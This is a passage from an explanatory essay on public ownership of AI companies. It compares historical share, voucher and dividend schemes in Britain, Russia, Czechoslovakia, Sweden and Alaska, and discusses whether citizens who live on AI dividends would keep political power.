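| BT | 1984 | 2.14 million | 3.37 million |

BT's shareholder register probably grew because the government sold two more large blocks of BT shares in 1991 and 1993. The figures are not an exact count of people because some holdings are in joint names.

The holdings that remained were mostly small. The Independent's *Why Sid could never win* reported that over half of individual shareholders owned shares in only one company and the average holding was worth about £1,000. (Sid was the imaginary small investor in the British Gas advertisements.) Large investors had also bought much of the stock at the start. According to Hansard (1996), only 34% of the BT shares on sale in 1984 went to the public offer, compared with 64% for British Gas.

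Individuals' share of the British stock market by value fell from about 54% in 1963 to 12% in 2020, according to ONS's *Ownership of UK quoted shares* (2022). It was 11.6% at the end of 2024, when overseas investors held a record 58.8%, according to the 2026 edition. Changes in method make the long trend hard to measure precisely, and many Britons now own shares indirectly through a pension. But the sales clearly did not give small investors a lasting hold on British companies.

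The privatisations may have left more people with some shares. About 7% of adults owned shares before the big sales, 22% in 1988, 25% in 2002 and 14% in 2022, according to survey data from the market research archive AMSR. In a broker's survey of people who took part in the privatisations, 21% had later built a portfolio, while 38% had sold their shares and invested no further, according to City A.M.'s *Shelved Natwest share sale could give much-needed stock market boost, broker says*.

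### Vouchers in Russia and Czechoslovakia

After communism, almost every company in Eastern Europe belonged to the state and few people had savings. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1994), in *Voucher privatization*, describe a Russian scheme they helped design. They argue that voters would not have accepted ordinary sales, because the only buyers would have been former officials, black-market traders and foreigners. Governments instead issued citizens vouchers to exchange for company shares, charging about 50 cents in Russia and about $35 in Czechoslovakia.

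Russians could also sell the voucher itself. As the programme ended in 1994, a poll reported by The Moscow Times found that 30% had sold theirs, 12% had given them away and 12% had done nothing with them. Others had handed their vouchers to unlicensed funds whose directors disappeared with the money.

A few people bought the vouchers that others sold. Kakha Bendukidze, an entrepreneur, collected a large number of them and used them to buy a controlling stake in Uralmash, an engineering company, for a fraction of its later price. *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) found that ten families or business groups owned 60.2% of the Russian stock market by June 2003. In every country in continental Europe, the ten largest families held less than 35%.

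Cheap vouchers explain only part of this. In the mid-1990s the government let bankers take controlling stakes in large resource companies in return for loans it never meant to repay, although most of the 22 largest owner groups did not start that way. Controlling owners also diluted small shareholders or took their property. If a company has 1 billion shares worth $100 each and its managers issue themselves another 1 billion at $10 each, the company is then worth $110 billion, or $55 a share. A citizens' fund with 50 million shares would lose $2.25 billion.

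Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had supported rapid privatisation, but in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) they concluded that it tends to produce this kind of self-dealing unless a country already has institutions that can control it. Concentrated ownership may have had some benefits for the companies. Guriev and Rachinsky estimate that in 2002 productivity grew about 8% more at the oligarchs' firms than at those of other private Russian owners, though the oligarchs may have picked firms with better prospects. Most Russians did not accept the result as fair. In a 2003 poll, 77% wanted the government to reconsider the privatisations at least in part.

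In Czechoslovakia, ownership became concentrated in investment funds. Few people registered for vouchers until the Harvard Fund and its competitors promised to buy back their shares at a guaranteed minimum price, according to *Market with Vouchers and Investment Funds*. Svejnar and Singer report that in the first wave, people placed 72% of all voucher points with funds, and the 13 largest funds received 56% of those, or about 40% of all points.

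These managers had little reason to improve the companies. Suppose a fund owns 20% of a factory and pays its manager 2% of the fund's value each year. If the manager raises the factory's value by $1 million, his annual fee rises by $4,000. If he instead gets the factory to sell machinery worth $1 million to his own company for $500,000, he makes $500,000. Economists call this "tunnelling", a term from the Czech experience, where many people still owned shares on paper after others had taken the value. *Investment Funds in Mass Privatization*, a World Bank note, found that Czech and Russian funds had either failed to raise the value of their holdings or failed to share the gains, and that dividends were extremely low.

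### Alaska's unsaleable shares

In 1971 the US Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims by transferring about 45 million acres, mostly to 12 regional corporations and more than 200 village corporations (Fitzpatrick 2021, *Alaska Native Lands and the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act (ANCSA)*). Eligible Natives alive on December 18, 1971 became the corporations' shareholders. Their shares are separate from the oil dividend that Alaska pays its residents.

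Owners cannot sell or pledge these shares, and creditors cannot take them in a bankruptcy, as *Issuing New Stock in Ancsa Corporations* explains. Congress meant the ban on sales to end after 20 years. As 1991 approached, Native leaders feared that outsiders would gain the land by buying the corporations, so they persuaded Congress to extend the ban. It now continues at each corporation unless its shareholders vote to lift it.

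A memo in the Reagan Library gives the objection that the extension took from individuals a right that shareholders of other companies take for granted. The objection has force because a shareholder who needs money for an operation cannot raise it from her shares, however valuable the corporation is.

The ban has kept ownership within the community. Half a century later, more than 3,000 Indigenous Alaskans with roots on the North Slope owned the corporation UIC, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2021). The corporations have also prospered. In 2016, 21 of them were on a magazine's list of Alaska's top 49 companies by revenue. But they started with land and money that most new companies lack.

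The ban did not help people born too late to be original owners. UIC gave each original owner 100 shares, but the newspaper interviewed a member of the next generation who had only ten, inherited from his mother. Inheritance divides holdings quickly. If someone with 100 shares leaves them equally to four children, each gets 25, and if each of those children does the same, each grandchild gets about six.

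According to Chugach Alaska, one of the regional corporations, a corporation may issue new shares to descendants, elders and people missed in the original enrolment. But if 1,000 owners with 100 shares each voted to issue 100 new shares to each of 1,000 descendants, every existing owner's portion of the dividends and votes would fall by half. Parents might accept that for their children's sake, but owners without children would only lose money.

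### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Swedish unions tried to avoid individual shares. In August 1975 Rudolf Meidner, an economist at LO, the main union confederation, and two colleagues proposed that companies above a certain size issue new shares each year, worth 10% to 20% of their profits, to funds that unions controlled. Unions had held back wage demands at the most profitable firms to keep pay equal across the economy, and Meidner wanted workers to own the extra profit this created.

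The company would keep its cash, but its private owners would slowly lose control. If annual profits are 10% of a company's value and it pays 20% of them in shares, it issues new shares equal to 2% of the existing ones each year. After t years the funds would own

1 − 1/1.02ᵗ

of the company, which reaches half after about 35 years. If profits were 20% of the company's value, the funds would have a majority in 18 years. Meidner expected this outcome and wanted it. He said that the unions meant to "deprive the old capital owners of their power".

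LO endorsed the plan in 1976, but the Social Democrats, the unions' allies in parliament, thought it too radical and weakened it repeatedly. According to *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists* (Westerberg, 2022), the party limited it in 1978 to companies with more than 500 employees. In 1981 it dropped the compulsory share issues, so the funds would have to buy shares on the stock market. Employers campaigned hard against even this version, and public opposition rose from 38% to 57% in a year. On October 4, 1983, at least 75,000 people marched against the funds in one of the largest demonstrations in Swedish history.

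Parliament passed the law that winter. The law created five regional funds within the public pension system and paid for them with a small payroll charge and a 20% tax on profits above 500,000 kronor. Each fund would receive 400 million kronor a year until 1990. Union representatives held seven of the nine seats on each board, but no fund could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company. By the end of 1991 the five together owned 2.6% of the Swedish stock market, which made them its eighth-largest owner.

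Government auditors found that Sweden's wage-earner funds performed slightly worse than comparable indexes. *Swedish wage-earner funds* (Pontusson and Kuruvilla, 1992) found that the funds generally met their financial goals but were too small to give workers much influence over companies.

A centre-right coalition won the 1991 election, and its first bill was to abolish the funds. By then the issue had faded. Voters had ranked it sixteenth in importance in 1985, and the share of entrepreneurs who called the funds their biggest threat had fallen from 72% in 1983 to 14% in 1988. The new government divided the assets between research foundations and venture capital companies, partly so that a future Social Democratic government could not bring the funds back. Firms that had paid the profits tax received shares in the venture capital companies. One of these companies, Bure, later invested in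 private schools and hospitals.

Supporters disagree about why the original plan failed. Jacobin's *Fifty Years Ago, Sweden Charted a Path to Socialism* (2025) blames frightened elites and still treats the plan as a blueprint. New Politics' *Why no socialism in Sweden?* puts more blame on the unions, which it describes as too centralised. A simpler explanation for the funds' abolition is that no Swede had an account in them or received a cheque from them, so the government could close them without visibly taking anything from voters.

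### Sale, inheritance and repeal

| Design | Can owners sell? | How newcomers and children get a stake | What repeal takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| British share sales | Yes, at once | They buy or inherit shares | Taking shares back from millions of owners |
| Russian and Czech vouchers | Yes | They buy or inherit shares | Cancelling claims that most citizens hold |
| Alaska Native corporations | No, unless shareholders vote to allow it | They inherit shares, or the corporation issues new ones | An act of Congress against the owners' wishes |
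| Swedish funds | No, since no individual owns any | They join the public pension system | A majority in parliament |

Personal ownership makes a stake harder to abolish. Boycko and colleagues report that the less reformist Russian government that came to power in January 1993 could not stop privatisation, because that would have made everyone's vouchers worthless. But people could easily sell their vouchers. Swedish workers could not sell their stake, but parliament ended it with one law. Alaska avoided both problems by giving people shares in their own names that they could not sell, but this left out most of the next generation.

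A designer of AI shares could copy the Alaskan rule and give every child a share at birth that ends when the holder dies. Each person's part would then shrink only as the population grew. Sanders's fund would also include newcomers, but it is closer to the Swedish design because a later Congress could abolish it by ordinary law.

These cases can't show how any of the designs would work with advanced AI. Russia's weak courts make it hard to tell how much of the concentration came from voluntary sales and how much from theft. Britain is a better test of voluntary selling because its courts protected small shareholders, many of whom sold anyway. But British buyers had chosen to invest and had the money to do so. Sweden's funds were too small to show what would happen if unions or citizens owned most of a company. In Alaska the shares represent ancestral land, so people may accept a ban on selling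 them more readily than they would for shares in a software company. People who had lost their wages to AI would probably feel more pressure to sell than any of these owners did.

### When an AI company keeps issuing shares

The public's percentage of a company shrinks when the company sells new shares to other people, by the same arithmetic that would have given Swedish unions a majority. AI companies need a great deal of money for computing and may raise some of it this way every year. This dilution would come on top of the one-time dilution that creates a public stake.

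Suppose a fund starts with 5% of an AI company and never buys or sells. If the company increases its number of shares by a fraction g each year, the fund's stake after t years is

5% / (1 + g)ᵗ.

The last column below shows what each of 340 million citizens would receive after 20 years if the company paid out $100 billion in profit. Without new shares, each would get $14.71.

| New shares each year | Stake after 10 years | Stake after 20 years | Each citizen's part of $100 billion |
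|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.1% | 3.4% | $9.90 |
| 5% | 3.1% | 1.9% | $5.54 |
| 10% | 1.9% | 0.7% | $2.19 |

The rates are assumptions, and a smaller percentage does not necessarily make the public poorer. If a $100 billion company sells $5 billion of new shares at a fair price, the fund's stake falls from 5% to 4.76%, but the company has $5 billion more in cash, so the stake is still worth $5 billion. If the new computers earn more than they cost, the fund gains along with the other shareholders. The fund loses money only if the company sells the shares too cheaply, as Russian managers did, or wastes the money it raises.

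The fund does lose voting power, and its percentage of the company's income shrinks even if the dollar amount grows. To stay at 5%, it would have to buy 5% of every new issue, or $250 million of shares in this example. A company spending all its money on computing would probably pay no dividends, so the fund would need cash from taxpayers or from selling its other shares. Sanders's bill would spare the fund this expense, because the bill's equity tax would apply again to every new issue.

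## Do citizens who live on dividends keep political power?

A public stake in AI lasts only as long as later governments honour it. If AI did nearly all the work, people who lived on dividends could still vote for governments that promised to honour the stake, but they would lose the leverage that comes from working and paying taxes.

### Why a government might stop needing its citizens

Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that states and companies look after ordinary people because they bring in money and can threaten a leader's hold on power through elections or revolt.

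A government builds schools, roads and courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. Suppose it costs $150,000 to educate a child, who then pays an extra $300,000 in tax over a working life, leaving the government $150,000 ahead. If software does the work that the child would have done, the government spends the $150,000 and collects no extra tax. Drago and Laine argue that the government will then have lost its financial reason to pay human teachers, even though parents may still want them.

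The government would instead get its revenue from taxes on AI companies and the firms that use their products. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. Drago and Laine would treat a shift towards figures like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's as a sign that the "intelligence curse" had begun. They named it after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow slowly and be badly governed. They expect the AI version to be stronger, because AI doesn't run out and can replace soldiers and officials as well as workers.

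*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that governments serve people partly because of elections, but perhaps even more because they depend on people to pay taxes, run offices and keep order. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey, and officers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. Autonomous weapons would remove that check, and surveillance software could help a government stop a protest before it starts. If AI systems also wrote and interpreted the law, citizens might struggle to understand it well enough to challenge it.

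Citizens can lose political power without anyone planning it. Countries adopt AI because their rivals do. Companies that profit from replacing people spend some of that profit on influencing politics, which helps them replace more people.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that people could grow richer through shares or a basic income while losing influence, which they call "relative disempowerment". Dividends don't prevent this, because they don't make the government depend on the people who receive them. A government needs people to work if it is to collect wage taxes, but it can tax dividends as long as the machines run, whoever owns the shares. Under Sanders's bill, a government short of cash could save $350 billion a year by withholding the fund's payout.

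### Owners, pensioners and protesters

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that if human wages end and AI systems earn none, all income goes to the people who own capital. Their spending would then determine what the economy produces. The document therefore predicts that power will pass to a small group of owners, executives and officials, rather than that humanity as a whole will lose it.

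This reply supports spreading ownership, since that would put more people among the buyers. But for someone living on a dividend, the most important part of the reply is its concession that a government might lose its incentive to serve anyone outside the small group of buyers.

Pensioners are a more encouraging example. A basic income advocate argues in *Won't basic income give too much power to whomever distributes it* that older Americans depend on Social Security, yet politicians fear them because they turn out to vote. *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* also mentions retired people's power, but argues that a democracy that no longer needed its voters would be fragile and survive mostly through inertia.

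Pensioners show that people can have political power without a job as long as elections decide who governs. But their example is not evidence that elections would keep that role if hardly anyone had a job, because pensioners live among workers who pay for their pensions and expect pensions of their own, and the state still needs those workers.

People might also resist before they lose their influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society moving towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Their account includes feedback that makes the problem worse but leaves out feedback that slows it, such as protests or new political coalitions. Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology itself does.

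This criticism is fair, and the dockworkers and actors show that organised workers can win terms from employers. But they won them while employers still needed their labour, so resistance probably has to come early. Irwin and colleagues likewise want governments to pass their proposed token tax before governments lose the incentive to do so.

### Governments that live on oil

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work. According to rentier state theory, a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and pay off important supporters, such as the army. Citizens who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends it, and the ruler has less need to offer them one.

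The theory doesn't predict whether the ruler will treat ordinary people well. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in such countries mainly to rulers' fear of revolt.

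Irwin and colleagues list Oman among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with that record. Oman better illustrates a different danger, because its people gained good public services without gaining the power to choose their government. An AI dividend could leave citizens in a similar position. Drago and Laine add that a ruler who spends money to prevent a revolt can stop spending once surveillance and drones make revolt hopeless.

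In a review of the evidence, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) finds that oil tends to keep authoritarian governments in power, increase corruption and help start civil wars in low- and middle-income countries. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy. Ross also cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies, which found that oil had a nontrivial negative effect on democracy. Other resources have no consistent link with dictatorship.

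Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, doubt that oil causes authoritarianism. Oil-rich countries may differ from others in lasting ways that favour dictators, such as their early history. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with its own past and found no sign that dependence on oil or minerals undermined democracy. Their 2011 version used data going back to 1800.

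In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed those data and concluded that each side was partly right. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as oil producers, the other dictatorships became democratic five times as often as the producers.

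They attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil profits. Until the late 1960s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. In the 1970s, governments took over the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts, and began to collect the profits themselves. Oil seems to have held back democracy only after rulers gained control of the income.

That finding is uncomfortable for supporters of a government-run AI fund, but it concerns dictatorships that failed to become democracies and doesn't show that oil destroys existing ones. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway is the best-known example. This gives the United States better odds than a dictatorship would have. But Norway's oil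 never replaced its teachers, tax officials or soldiers, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a democracy stops needing its people.

A government may also find AI profits harder to capture than oil profits. It can seize an oil field because the oil company can't move the field abroad. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that oil companies asked governments for access to a resource, whereas AI companies present themselves as suppliers of one. A country that imports its AI has no equivalent asset to seize, and the foreign company can refuse to sell.

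### Who owned the oil after the Soviet Union

If the trouble starts when rulers control the money, letting others own or control the resource might help. Jones Luong and Weinthal tested this idea in *Oil is Not a Curse* by comparing Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Russia, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. All five had oil or gas and inherited Soviet institutions, but they chose different arrangements for owning and controlling the resource. Kazakhstan relied on foreign companies. Azerbaijan's government kept ownership but gave up much of the control, while Russia sold most of its oil industry to domestic private owners in the 1990s.

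Jones Luong and Weinthal conclude that the form of ownership, rather than the mineral wealth itself, causes the damage. When the state owns and runs the industry, officials can take money from it without agreeing on rules with anyone. Private domestic owners want protection from sudden demands, and the government wants a reliable income, so both have a reason to write a clear tax code. In a related article, Weinthal and Jones Luong argue that in some countries domestic private ownership would restrain political leaders more effectively than the usual remedies.

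Russia also shows how quickly that restraint can fail. In 2003 the authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who controlled the oil company Yukos, and a state-owned company later took over Yukos's main assets. Five countries are too few to separate the effect of ownership from their other differences.

The argument offers some support for putting AI shares in citizens' own names, because this would keep part of the wealth outside the government. But Russia's oil owners were able to bargain with the state because a few people controlled whole companies. If Americans divided $7 trillion of AI shares equally, each would have about $20,600. No single owner could bargain with a government on that basis, so the owners would need an organisation to bargain for them.

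### Alaska's dividend

Alaska, a democracy, has paid its residents, including children, a public dividend every year since 1982. The dividend comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund. Since 1976 the state constitution has required at least a quarter of Alaska's mineral royalties to go into the fund. Politicians can spend the fund's earnings, but not the principal. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, puts the fund's value at $91 billion. The dividend peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 in 2026.

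Alaska's dividend does not seem to have stopped people from working. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose job markets had followed a similar path before the payments began. It found no effect on the share of people with a job, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One possible reason is that residents spend the dividend locally, which creates work for other people. But this result is weak evidence about life without wages, because the 2026 payment would have to be 50 times larger to replace a $60,000 salary.

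Alaskans have defended the dividend with mixed success. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than four-fifths of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to help balance the state budget. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, which cut it to $1,022.

A state senator and two former senators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend was not automatic, so legislators had to approve the money each year and the governor could veto it. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising larger dividends and repayment of the earlier cuts, but the legislature did not deliver what he had promised.

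Lawmakers had meanwhile begun to use the fund to pay for state government. A 2018 law lets them draw 5% of its average value over several recent years. If that average is $80 billion, they can draw $4 billion. A $1,200 dividend for 600,000 people would take $720 million of that, less than a fifth, and most of the rest could go to public services.

So many voters receive the cheque that abolishing it would be very risky for a politician. Sweden's wage-earner funds never had a comparable group of voters behind them. Support from the cheque's recipients has not protected the size of the payment, however. Dividends compete with schools and roads for the same money, so legislators who cut them can say they are serving the same residents in another way.

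### What owning shares does to people's politics

Ownership may also change what citizens want from a government. Researchers can't test this by comparing shareholders with everyone else, because people who buy shares tend to be richer and may already hold different views. Two experiments avoided this problem by giving financial assets to randomly chosen people.

In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) recruited 1,345 likely voters before Israel's 2015 election. They gave some of them Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. People who received assets became roughly 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to vote for parties that favoured the peace process. Jha and Shayo found that these people had become more aware of the economic risks of conflict, and the effect was similar whichever side's assets they held.

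In *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (2021), Margalit and Shayo gave a national sample of people in England money to invest over six weeks. Those who invested in shares moved to the right on questions about equality, personal responsibility and economic policy. Margalit and Shayo think this happened because investors became more familiar with markets and distrusted them less.

Both experiments suggest that even a small holding can shift political views, though in different directions. The experiments lasted only weeks, and participants made their own trades. A citizen who receives a yearly cheque from a public fund would make no trades and might hardly think about the companies the fund invests in. But a lifelong dividend could have more time to change someone's views.

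If people came to identify with the companies, a dividend could weaken public support for regulating AI. Suppose a safety rule cut the value of Sanders's $7 trillion fund by 10%. The yearly payment would fall from $1,029 to $926, giving every citizen a reason to oppose the rule. Losing $103 might not matter to someone with a $60,000 salary, but a 10% cut would matter much more if the dividend were large enough to live on.

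### The 69% poll

Public ownership of AI is popular in principle. In June 2026, around the time Sanders introduced his bill, the research firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults. It asked, in Schena's paraphrase, whether the government should require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, and 69% supported the idea (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*).

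In a random sample of that size, chance would usually move the result by only about two percentage points. The question's wording could move it much more, as Stanciuc also notes. Some people might change their answer if they learned the payment would be about $1,000 a year, or that the transfer would reduce the value of their pension. Opinion can also change once opponents start to campaign, as it did over Sweden's wage-earner funds.

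A poll can't show whether people would choose a candidate because of this issue, or defend the fund ten years later if a government wanted to spend the money on something else. It also measures what voters think while most of them still have jobs and politicians still need their support.

### A claim on the money and a say over AI

Alaska's experience gives good reason to think that people who received an AI dividend would vote to defend it. They would mainly want a larger and more reliable cheque, and the easiest way to get one might be to let AI companies grow faster. A claims handler who lived on the dividend could vote to protect it in every election and still have no say in whether an insurer replaced its remaining staff or a developer released a dangerous model.

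Citizens would need separate rights to influence those decisions, however large their dividend. For example, a law could let them elect the people who vote the fund's shares, instead of leaving the choice to the president and congressional leaders. It could also require a public vote before the fund supported a merger between two leading developers. These powers would be useful even if the dividend were tiny.

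A constitution could protect the dividend itself. Alaska's protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, so a governor was able to halve the payment with a veto. An amendment that fixed the payout would be much harder for later governments to reverse. It would still depend on officials obeying the courts, and on police and soldiers refusing to help a leader who ignored court rulings. If AI systems did those jobs, the dividend's safety would depend on the instructions their operators gave them.
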